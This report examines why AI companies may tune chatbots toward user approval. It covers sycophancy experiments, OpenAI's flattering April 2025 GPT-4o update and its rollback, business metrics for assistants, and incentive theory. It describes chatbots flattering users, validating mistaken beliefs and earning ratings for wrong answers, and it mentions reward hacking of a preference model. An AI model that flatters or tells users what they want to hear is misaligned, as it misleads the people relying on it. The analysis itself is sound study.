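The longest trial here found little sign over three weeks that people enjoy praise at first and tire of it later, a change that a single session can't detect. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* assigned 1,364 people to a supportive, neutral or challenging chatbot or to no chatbot, and those with a chatbot discussed personal topics with it every other day. The supportive chatbot's users consistently found their conversations more helpful than the other groups did, and they felt increasingly understood. They also became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral chatbot, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. Three weeks is still short compared with the months or years that people spend with a commercial assistant.

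What people say they want can also differ from what they choose. Yang and colleagues cite research in which truthfulness was the most common thing people asked of AI, yet most people in the three-way comparison picked the chatbot that made them feel understood. Cheng and colleagues measured only whether participants intended to return. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants made a choice that could take effect, but only for one more short conversation. Neither experiment tracked whether paying customers stayed. The closest evidence is Meta's finding that new users who left more hearts were more likely to be active in their second week, but users leave hearts to show approval of many things besides agreement.

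Commercial incentives therefore better explain why companies keep the present level of agreement than why they would raise it. A company that made its assistant more critical about personal matters could reasonably fear lower ratings and fewer return visits. No experiment here shows that a company would gain customers by making its assistant more flattering.

### Does competition help users?

Customers who dislike flattery can switch to another assistant, so competition might limit sycophancy even if no company sets out to reduce it. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which users of competing assistants do nearly as well as they would with one that shared their goals perfectly, even though none of the available assistants does.

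Their main assumption is that the companies' biases roughly cancel out. Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of taking action a when the facts are y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be the value to company i. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative, and a constant c such that

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every set of facts, where ε is a small error. In other words, some weighted combination of the companies' goals has to come close to the user's own.

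Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults medical assistants sponsored by rival drug companies. Each assistant favors good treatment but also its sponsor's drug. If every drug's maker has an assistant in the market, the preferences for particular drugs cancel out when averaged, leaving only the shared interest in good treatment.

The paper's third result comes closest to how people buy an assistant. Each company commits to how its assistant will behave. The user then works out how good her decisions would be with each assistant and uses only the best one. When no company can gain by changing only its own assistant, the user does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned one. The team's simulations matched this prediction.

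Sycophancy may break the main assumption. Suppose every company gains a little when users follow their initial leanings, perhaps because those users come back more often. Company i's goal is then u + bᵢ·f, where f is 1 if the user follows her initial leaning and 0 otherwise, and every bᵢ is positive. Averaging these goals gives u plus a positive multiple of f, so the bias remains however the companies are weighted. It would disappear only if some company had no such interest or gained from changing users' minds. Every model in the 54-model comparison leaned toward the user, which suggests that this problem is real, although a model's behavior is only indirect evidence of its maker's goals.

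The result also holds only if users choose the assistant that leads to the best decisions. Many people in the three-way comparison chose the one that understood them best, and El and Zou's experiments showed that an audience unable to check claims can reward false ones. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly preferred the chatbot that gave better advice, but a difference of 0.07 points on a five-point scale would put little pressure on a company to improve.

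Competition should therefore help most where customers can check the results. A business that tests rival assistants on questions from its own records, where it already knows the answers, is close to the user in the theory. Someone asking whether they were right to walk out on a friend usually can't find out which assistant gave the better advice.

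## Why did OpenAI release an update its own testers doubted?

OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 because users in a trial liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the new version seemed off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial. A week after the launch, the company described the decision as "the wrong call".

Beyond the company's own statements, the evidence comes mainly from two newspapers. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), in *The New York Times*, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), in *The Wall Street Journal*, cites an internal memo and unnamed people who worked on the models. The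 two accounts are largely consistent, even though the *Times* sued OpenAI over copyright in 2023 and the *Journal*'s owner has a licensing deal with the company.

### How user approval became a target

In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told the *Times* that this was "controversial at the time". OpenAI's researchers were used to judging a system by whether it impressed people, and some asked why it mattered if anyone used it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important yardstick by April 2025.

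User approval also became part of training. ChatGPT showed people two answers side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Staff called this LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". People who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But one of them did far better than expected when OpenAI entered it anonymously on LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by similar votes.

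GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. One person who worked on it described the effect of user signals on daily use as "a 'wow' bump", though the *Journal* gives no figure. The model could also handle speech and images, which may have attracted users regardless of its conversational manner. Staff could track on internal dashboards how much the model contributed to daily user numbers, and the company praised those numbers at staff meetings.

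Some employees warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, according to the same people, but engineers kept using them in later updates. In an August 2024 entry in its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI announced an update that ChatGPT users "tend to prefer", but admitted that it could not say exactly how the new responses differed.

### The April 2025 decision

In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, began receiving puzzling emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. He asked colleagues to look into them. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the *Times* that this put the new behavior "on our radar".

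The company was preparing another GPT-4o update at the time, with several changes, including better memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Engineers built many versions, kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and tested those on a small number of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one version, known internally as HH, stood out. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

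Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A team member told the *Times* that HH felt off, was too eager to keep conversations going, and validated users in exaggerated language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI's published account is milder. The company acknowledges that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but says nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing. Some testers worried about changes in tone and style, and some said the model felt "slightly off". Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal testing. The difference matters because managers can more easily overrule a vague complaint about tone than a specific warning that the model flatters people.

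No test in the release process could show whether the testers' doubts were justified. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the process. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly checked whether a malicious user could cause harm. The company also tested for invented facts and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block a release, so even a measured rise in false answers might not have stopped HH's release.

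OpenAI says it finally had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", despite good evaluations and trial results. It launched the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

The choice was easier to defend then than it is now. OpenAI had already released several updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, and it expected this one to be fairly subtle. It could also restore the previous version in about a day. The testers' doubts might have been a matter of taste, and in its account, OpenAI doesn't say how often testers object to versions that turn out fine.

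Users in the trial preferred HH to its predecessor, but the trial couldn't show whether flattery was the reason. HH differed from its predecessor in several ways, and some users may have liked its better memory or problem-solving. Its success therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the experiment in which people slightly disliked a chatbot that was more sycophantic than usual.

### Four days in public

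OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". By Saturday he had conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive praise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

Vocal users immediately disliked the new version. One asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot answered that it "has potential". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

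OpenAI found that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had probably combined to cause the problem. Together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the thumbs ratings had probably made the problem worse. The *Times* gives a simpler explanation, that OpenAI put too much weight on exchanges users had liked. OpenAI presented its finding as an early assessment, and outsiders can't check it without the reward weights.

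In its first statement, OpenAI also blamed its focus on "short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. If the employees' account is right, that explanation is incomplete, because HH also did better on daily return visits, at least in a brief trial.

### The version that came back was also sycophantic

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, the version it had released in late March. The company described GG as having "more balanced behavior", which was probably true compared with HH. But GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman wrote on X had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". eWeek, a trade publication, also traced the complaints about flattery to the March update.

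Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further than GG because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. Unlike the decision to launch HH, this one came after Altman had publicly acknowledged the sycophancy. The company accepted some of it to keep improvements in other kinds of accuracy, so GG remained the default for hundreds of millions of people.

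Schechner and colleagues report that in the spring OpenAI declared a "code orange", an internal alert that moved more staff and resources to addressing sycophancy. The company says it also adjusted training so that user feedback would not have too much influence.

### Users protest against a cooler model

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Researchers at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media later found GPT-5 better at recognizing mental health problems. But many users found it cold, and some felt they had lost a friend.

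Within days, Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. "ok, we hear you all on 4o", he wrote on Reddit (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). The company learned from the protests that reducing agreement could hurt it too, but they are a poor measure of how much, because people were objecting to the sudden loss of a familiar product as well as to the new one's tone.

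Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) claims more broadly that efforts to make ChatGPT less sycophantic reduced engagement. The column gives no figure or source, and its author discloses that his boyfriend works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic. ChatGPT's growth did slow, but competition may explain much of the slowdown. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* reports that monthly users of Google's Gemini rose by about 30 percent between August and November 2025, while ChatGPT's rose by 5 percent.

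### From "Code Orange" to "code red"

In October 2025, Turley declared another "Code Orange" to speed up growth. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack told the *Times* that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by year's end.

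A faster or more capable product could also attract people, so a target like this doesn't require flattery. OpenAI was working on safety in the same month and reported a 65 percent cut in responses that fell short of its mental health guidelines. Hannah Wong, a company spokesperson, told the *Times* that OpenAI wanted to help users "thrive and reach their goals" and defended its attention to return visits.

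Altman raised the alert to "code red" on December 1. His memo told employees to pause side projects for eight weeks and concentrate on ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed the memo through its own unnamed sources. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, discussed the alert on stage a week later, and Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying it would help the company "focus".

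According to the *Journal*, the top priority in the memo was to improve the model through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues interpret this as an order to rely more on the kind of feedback that had made GPT-4o sycophantic. They report that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now benefit from the higher engagement. Their reading of the memo is plausible, but "better use" could also mean filtering the signals more carefully. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing to make ChatGPT warmer "without it becoming overly agreeable".

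User preferences can affect accuracy without any flattery, as a small change to GPT-5.2 shows. OpenAI's reasoning models work through a problem before answering, which tends to help with hard questions but takes longer. On January 10, 2026, the company cut GPT-5.2's thinking time at two of its settings because it had "observed users prefer faster responses". OpenAI described such changes as an attempt to balance answer quality against speed, and it let users choose a longer setting.

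### GPT-4o's retirement and the lawsuits

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The company said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because only paying customers could use it, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat.

People briefed on the decision to retire GPT-4o told *The Wall Street Journal* (2026) that officials had also justified it in internal meetings by saying the company found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement. One user credited GPT-4o with talking him out of suicide, while lawyers for other users and their families blamed it for deaths and delusions. OpenAI called these cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was still improving how ChatGPT responds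 to distress. Businesses and programmers who used GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface kept their access at first.

OpenAI kept adjusting ChatGPT's manner in both directions. In January 2026 it made the default personality of its everyday model more conversational, and in February it made the responses "more measured and grounded". In March it cut back on teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which can tempt people to keep talking.

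State governments began to investigate whether OpenAI had used sycophancy to keep people coming back. On June 12, forty-two attorneys general demanded company records on sycophancy, user retention and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Eight states sued in October. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement. California filed its own suit in November over allegedly deceptive safety claims.

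A private complaint, Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), goes further, alleging that OpenAI built GPT-4o "to maximize engagement". The public evidence supports the narrower claim that OpenAI trained the model on what users liked and that, according to employees, return visits helped HH stand out in the trial. That does not prove anyone set out to make users dependent, though the records that states have demanded may reveal more about the company's intentions.

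### What did the decision-makers know?

Before the April launch, people at OpenAI had reasons to expect trouble. Published research had shown that training on human preferences could reward agreement, and staff had warned about relying too much on user signals. Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI policy researcher, told the *Times* that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The Model Behavior team then raised doubts about HH itself. Neither newspaper establishes how many of these warnings reached the people who approved the launch.

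OpenAI had not measured how sycophantic HH was, and there is no public evidence that it had estimated how many more wrong answers HH would give. It had measured how often users in the trial chose HH and how often they came back. The decision-makers were weighing these gains against a drawback they only suspected, so the launch is not a clear case of a company knowingly accepting a loss of accuracy.

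OpenAI could have measured sycophancy, however. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had its own research on related behavior and was concerned enough to discuss the risk internally. It may have left out such a test because other work seemed more urgent, and nothing public suggests that its leaders deliberately avoided measuring the problem. But the testers' objection was easier to dismiss without a measurement to support it.

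The later decisions come closer to accepting a known drawback. When OpenAI restored GG and then brought back GPT-4o in August, its leaders knew the model tended to flatter people, even if they didn't know how much harm this did. By late October, Altman was saying publicly that GPT-4o was "causing some users harm that they really didn't want", while promising to keep it available to paying adults for the time being.

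OpenAI handled another faulty update differently in June 2025. It had released a new version of o4-mini, a smaller model, to improve the length of its responses. OpenAI already had automated monitoring that measured flagged content. Within a week, the monitoring detected an increase, and the company withdrew the update.

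## How do businesses that buy AI assistants judge them?

Businesses that buy AI assistants tend to judge them by customer ratings, cost, and how many queries they close without a human. None of these measures shows whether an answer was correct. Businesses have a strong reason to care about accuracy because they may have to pay when an answer is wrong, but there is little evidence on how much this affects what they buy.

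### The usual measures

Companies calculate these measures in slightly different ways, so the table gives a common version of each. In the example for the first four, a clothing store's assistant confidently tells a customer she has 90 days to return a coat, when the limit is 30. In the example for the last, an employee gets the same wrong answer from a staff tool.

| Measure | Common calculation | Why the wrong answer scores well |
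|---|---|---|
| Customer-satisfaction score | Average survey rating, or the share of ratings that are 4 or 5 out of 5 | The customer rates the chat while she still believes the answer |
| Share of queries closed without a human | Chats that end without a transfer to staff, divided by all chats | She has the answer she wanted, so she doesn't ask for a person |
| Resolution rate | Queries counted as solved, divided by all queries | She says her question is settled, or doesn't come back within the few days that the company checks |
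| Cost per contact | Total support spending, divided by the number of contacts | The chat is short and takes no staff time |
| Share of employees using the tool | Employees who used it in a given period, divided by those with access | The misinformed employee still counts as a user |

Resolution rate comes closest to measuring accuracy, because some wrong answers bring customers back. Cost per contact can hide even those errors. Suppose an automated chat costs $1 and every customer has to return once because the first answer was wrong. The cost per contact is still $1, although each solved problem costs $2.

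*Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations* (Yalcinkaya and Bidwell, 2026) reviews 197 articles on AI at work. It notes that organizations often report adoption as the percentage of active users, which doesn't show whether they use the tool for anything worthwhile. It cites a McKinsey report in which 90 percent of surveyed companies had invested in AI but fewer than 40 percent reported measurable gains. Workers trust an AI tool more when it is reliable, but also when it is responsive, personalized and human-like. An employer that picks the tool its staff use most may therefore be choosing partly on how the tool interacts with them.

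### Ratings and solved problems at Alibaba

A large trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba tested whether better ratings go along with more solved problems. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 recently hired support agents over four weeks in early 2024. The research team includes two Alibaba employees. Alibaba randomly gave about half of the agents an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it. They handled 2.56 million chats, and customers rated about 15 percent of them.

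Access to the assistant raised the average rating from 3.46 by 0.042 points on a five-point scale and lowered the share of dissatisfied ratings by 1.2 percentage points. But it had no detectable effect on how many customers came back with the same issue within three days, which happened after 38 percent of chats.

The gain in ratings was small partly because agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. To estimate what the suggestions did when agents used them, the team relied on a method that amounts to

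effect of use = effect of access ÷ increase in use

The published estimates imply that access raised use by about 23 percentage points. An agent who switched from never to always using the assistant would therefore gain about 0.18 points (0.042 ÷ 0.23). Repeat contacts did not change even on this estimate.

Ratings and repeat contacts diverged most among agents with the lowest ratings before the trial. Access to the assistant raised the bottom fifth's ratings by 0.81 points but did not significantly change their repeat contacts. Among the top fifth, ratings fell by 0.28 points and repeat contacts rose by 0.9 percentage points, possibly because the assistant disrupted how they handled several chats at once.

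Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant improved the conversation without changing what agents could offer. Agents replied faster and took more of a lead, but company rules still limited the refunds and exchanges they could approve.

The trial is good evidence that ratings can rise without any improvement in results. But it isn't evidence of an accuracy cost, because repeat contacts did not rise on average and the trial did not compare a more pleasing assistant with a more accurate one. Repeat contacts are also an imperfect sign of error, since customers may believe a wrong answer and not return within three days, or may return to dispute a correct refusal. The team also compared the assistant's diagnoses with the issue that agents recorded at the end of the chat, but an assistant can diagnose the issue correctly and still give bad advice.

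An influential earlier study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond similarly leaves open whether AI assistance gave customers more correct answers. According to Ni and colleagues' summary, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT helped technical-support agents, especially less skilled and less experienced ones, resolve more problems per hour, while service quality did not change on average. But agents can resolve more problems per hour by closing cases faster, even if their advice is no more accurate.

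### Who paid for Air Canada's wrong answer?

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that people who had already traveled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the airline did not accept applications after travel, as it explained on a page the chatbot linked to. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied for the reduced fare within a week, and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. An employee eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

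British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

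Rivers found that Air Canada had committed negligent misrepresentation. To prove this, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and carelessly gave false or misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. The airline argued that the correct policy was elsewhere on its site, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

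So Moffatt bore the cost of the error for about 15 months, and then the airline did. No chatbot supplier was a party to the case. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the chatbot may not have used generative AI.

Some of the usual measures could easily have missed this error. Moffatt applied for the refund six days after the chat, too late to count as a repeat contact under Alibaba's three-day rule. Moffatt phoned the airline on the day of the chat, but the call was to ask how large the discount would be.

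The ruling by itself gives deployers only a modest reason to check their assistants. The legal standard was reasonable care, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might win a similar case. Other courts do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal, and the sum was small. If one misled customer in a hundred pursued and won a claim of this size, each wrong answer would cost the company about C$8 on average. Liability should matter much more to a bank or a hospital, where a wrong answer can cause a far larger loss.

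### Klarna's partial return to human staff

Klarna, a Swedish lender that lets shoppers pay in installments, launched an assistant built with OpenAI in February 2024. A month later, it announced that the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In the announcement, reprinted in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, Klarna also said that customers were about as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents and were resolving their issues in less than 2 minutes, down from 11.

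Klarna called its assistant "more accurate in errand resolution" because repeat inquiries had fallen by 25 percent. That drop is better evidence than a satisfaction score, but it has the same weakness as Alibaba's measure. The comparison with human agents would also favor the assistant if it received the easier questions.

By May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, was less satisfied. He told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (reprinted in The Star as *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, 2025). He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

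Fortune (2025) took Siemiatkowski's remarks to mean that chatbots are worse than humans at some jobs. But he may also have been talking about human agents, because Klarna had outsourced more of its operations while cutting costs. He hoped that the new recruits, only two of whom had started, would eventually replace the few thousand outsourced agents who still worked for the company.

Klarna kept its assistant, which was still handling two-thirds of inquiries in mid-2025, a spokesperson told CX Dive. In Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (September 2025), Siemiatkowski said the company had "over indexed" on using AI to cut costs and had spent six months correcting course. Two months later, he said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025).

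Klarna's accounts make it hard to tell how much the assistant saved. Fintech Takes (2025), a newsletter, found in the company's stock-market filing that customer service and operations cost $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. The larger fall came before the assistant launched. Klarna (2025) reported that these costs rose to $53 million in the third quarter of 2025, from $44 million a year earlier. Revenue grew even faster, and the company did not explain why costs rose, so it is unclear whether hiring more people contributed.

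None of these figures measures how often the assistant gave wrong answers. But the case suggests that a company can report good satisfaction and repeat-contact figures while its chief executive believes that quality has fallen. He attributes the decline to too much attention to cost, which is a different problem from trying too hard to please customers.

### When does accuracy pay?

Businesses that deploy AI assistants have strong reason to favor accuracy when mistakes are expensive for customers and come to light quickly. The reason is stronger if the law makes the business pay for those mistakes, or if an unhappy customer would otherwise have kept buying. An assistant that helps accountants file tax returns every year meets these conditions better than one that suggests films to people on a free trial.

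*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how customers with more at stake can sustain a more careful service. In the model, companies buy answers from an AI developer, check them, and resell them to users. Users can't see how much checking a company does, but they notice when an answer is wrong and then leave for good.

More checking means fewer errors:

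h = h₀ × exp(−β × effort)

Here h₀ is the share of answers that would be wrong without any checking, h is the share that are still wrong after it, and β is how well the checking works. A company will keep checking only if the cost is no greater than the future profit it protects:

c ≤ δ × (h₀ − h) × V

The cost of checking is c, and the future profit from a customer who stays is V. Checking reduces the chance of losing that customer by h₀ − h. The next period counts δ times as much as this one, where δ is between 0 and 1.

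In the paper's numerical example, 20 percent of unchecked answers from the cheaper AI model are wrong, β is 0.7 and δ is 0.95. One unit of checking effort costs 0.125 and cuts the error rate to about 10 percent. That effort is worthwhile if the customer will bring in at least 0.125 ÷ (0.95 × 0.10), or about 1.3, in future profit. If δ is 0, future business has no value and checking is never worth its cost.

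Customers with more at stake gain more from checking, which justifies charging enough to sustain it. In the example, getting a right answer instead of a wrong one is worth 13 to a high-stakes user and 2.5 to a low-stakes user. Everyone buys the same service, so companies check more as the share of high-stakes users grows. The model therefore predicts more careful and more expensive assistants in fields such as law and medicine.

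Checking stops increasing once low-stakes users would no longer find the service worth its price. At that level of checking, 3 to 5 percent of answers are still wrong according to the paper's formula, depending on which AI model the company buys, although the figure given in the text is below 2 percent.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that users notice every error. If they noticed only one in ten, checking would protect a tenth as much business, and a customer would have to be worth about 13 instead of 1.3 to justify the same effort. People are especially likely to miss a mistake that agrees with what they already believed. Fear of losing customers may therefore do little to prevent the errors that sycophancy causes, even in a market where customers have a lot at stake.

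### Do business buyers restrain developers?

Business buyers could push developers toward accuracy, because they can test rival assistants on their own records and may have to compensate customers for an assistant's mistakes, as Air Canada did. If enough of a developer's income came from such buyers, the developer would lose money by selling an agreeable but inaccurate model.

Businesses could also repeat the pattern seen among consumers. A store's managers may see satisfaction scores every day but hear about a wrong answer only when someone complains. A manager who has to show that employees use a new tool has a reason to choose one they like.

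A business may accept a less accurate assistant because it is cheap, even if customers like it no better than the alternative. Cost seems to have mattered more than satisfaction at Klarna, so some of the errors that businesses tolerate may have nothing to do with tuning assistants for approval.

The most reasonable guess is that buyers restrain developers where buyers routinely check answers against known facts, and do so much less in ordinary customer service, but there is almost no direct evidence for this. Iyidogan and Ozkes offer a theory but no data on real purchases. Alibaba developed its own assistant, so its trial can't show how a buyer influences a supplier. Klarna's executives talked publicly about staffing and costs, but not about asking OpenAI for a more accurate model. Stronger evidence would include contracts and test results that show what buyers demanded, and records of what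 developers changed in response.

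## Why do measured targets crowd out accuracy?

Employees tend to focus on whatever their employer measures and rewards, and user approval takes much less work to measure than accuracy. A team that changes an AI assistant can see within days whether more users come back, but someone has to check the assistant's answers to find out whether more of them are wrong. Researchers have studied this kind of problem in other organizations for decades. Their work explains how measurement could lead an AI company to neglect accuracy, but it doesn't prove that any company has done so for this reason.

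### Rewarding one thing while hoping for another

An American insurance company tried to judge how accurately its staff paid surgical claims by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they were underpaid, but often kept quiet when they were overpaid. Doctors' statements often didn't show which of two procedures a patient had had, and writing to ask would have slowed payment, which the company also measured. New employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" The example comes from *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), which updates Kerr's 1975 article.

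Thumbs-up ratings have the same weakness as the insurer's count of complaints. A customer who is overpaid has little reason to complain, and a user has little reason to object when the assistant confirms their mistaken belief.

Kerr blames such reward systems partly on managers' fondness for simple numerical standards, and partly on some parts of a job being easier to see than others. He also notes that companies seldom check whether a new management program works, because the people who would check are often the ones who introduced it. A manager who persuaded a company to buy an AI assistant has a similar reason not to look for its mistakes.

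Another of Kerr's explanations is hypocrisy, meaning that managers may already be getting the behavior they want, whatever they say in public. If an AI company's leaders care more about growth than accuracy, its choice of measures reflects that preference, and better measures alone would change little.

Two laws describe what happens to a number when people act on it. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people rely on a number for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to track. His example was the Nixon administration's crackdown on crime, which he said mainly led officials to leave crimes out of the records or list them as less serious ones. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it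 ceases to be a good measure." The Inexact Sciences' online essay *Surrogation* quotes both laws.

Campbell's example involves people who falsify records, but a satisfaction score can become misleading without any cheating. Suppose users at first give more thumbs-ups to answers that solve their problems. The company then trains its assistant to earn thumbs-ups, and the assistant gets some of the additional ones by praising users. Users are still rating honestly, but a high rating is now weaker evidence that the answer worked. The reward-hacking experiments showed the same pattern in a preference model's score.

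### A team with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how an employer should reward people when it can measure only some of their work. In one example, a teacher teaches both basic skills, which a standardized test can measure, and more advanced thinking, which they assume it can't. A bonus for test scores may make the teacher work harder, but it can draw effort away from teaching advanced thinking.

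A simplified version of their model can describe a team working on an AI assistant. The team puts effort *s* into satisfaction and effort *a* into accuracy, at a total cost of

½s² + ½a² + ½sa

The first two terms make each extra unit of effort on a task more costly than the one before. The last term makes each task more costly as the team does more of the other.

The company rewards the team with α for each unit of *s*. The reward could be money, promotion or praise. The company can't measure *a* and doesn't reward it, but the team takes pride in accurate work and values each unit at 1. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise assume that teachers will teach some advanced thinking without a bonus.

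The team does best when the last unit of effort on each task brings in exactly what it costs:

s + ½a = α

a + ½s = 1

For α between 0.5 and 2, the solution is s = (4α − 2)/3 and a = (4 − 2α)/3. The table shows three cases. Its last column assumes the company gains 2 from each unit of either kind of effort. To that gain it adds the value the team places on accuracy, and then it subtracts the cost of the effort. The reward cancels out because the team receives what the company pays.

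| Reward for satisfaction (α) | Effort on satisfaction | Effort on accuracy | Total benefit to company and team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

When α is 2, the company rewards satisfaction at its full value, which would be sensible if satisfaction were the team's only task. The team then stops working on accuracy altogether, even though it cares about accuracy as much as before, and the total benefit is lower than with either weaker reward.

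The remedy is therefore to reward the measured task less. If the company can measure satisfaction without error, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward becomes

α = B_s − B_a × (C_sa / C_aa)

B_s and B_a are what the company gains from a unit of effort on satisfaction and on accuracy. C_sa is how much harder an extra unit of one task makes the next unit of the other, and C_aa is how quickly accuracy work gets harder as the team does more of it. In this example C_sa/C_aa is ½, so the best reward is 2 − 2 × ½ = 1. If a unit of effort on accuracy were worth 3 instead of 2, the best reward would fall to 0.5. It would fall further if the satisfaction score were unreliable and the team disliked rewards that depend on luck.

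Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best bonus for a measured task can be zero. In their example, a building contractor also does essential work that the customer cannot measure, and can move effort freely between tasks. Any bonus would pull all the contractor's effort toward the measured work. They use similar reasoning to explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage.

A company can also give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, then reward the first person strongly without drawing the second away from accuracy. Or it can restrict the competing activity directly, for example by capping the weight of thumbs-ups in training. OpenAI moved toward this in 2025 when it adjusted its use of user feedback.

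These conclusions depend on the two tasks competing. If the last term of the cost were −½sa, work on satisfaction would make accuracy work easier, and a stronger reward for satisfaction would raise both. Some improvements probably work this way. A more capable AI model can give better answers that users also like more, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the newer of their two models more useful. But this analysis covers only how a team divides its effort. When users prefer the wrong answer, the team has to choose between pleasing them and being right, however much time it has.

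The example also shows that it can be reasonable to reward one thing while hoping for another. When α is 1, the company pays only for satisfaction and still gets accuracy, because the team cares about it. Boettger and Greer (1994) defended such arrangements in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, a reply to Kerr. They argued that organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once and may need rewards that look inconsistent.

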